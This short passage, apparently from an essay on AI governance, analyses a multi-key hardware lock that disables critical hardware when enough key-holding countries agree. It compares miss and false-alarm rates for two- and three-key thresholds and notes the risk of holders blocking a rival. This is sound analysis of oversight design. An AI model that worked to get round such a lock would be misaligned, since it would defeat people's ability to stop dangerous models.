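Bostrom mentions a lock that would share that judgement more widely by disabling critical hardware when a set number of key holders agree. Suppose five countries held keys and any two could trigger the lock. If they had the same error rates as the earlier judges, and independent information, they would miss 3 percent of dangerous models and stop 8 percent of safe ones, both lower rates than one judge's. But two countries might also use their keys to hold back a rival. Requiring three keys would make that harder and bring false alarms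 below 1 percent, but the holders would then miss 16 percent of dangerous models.
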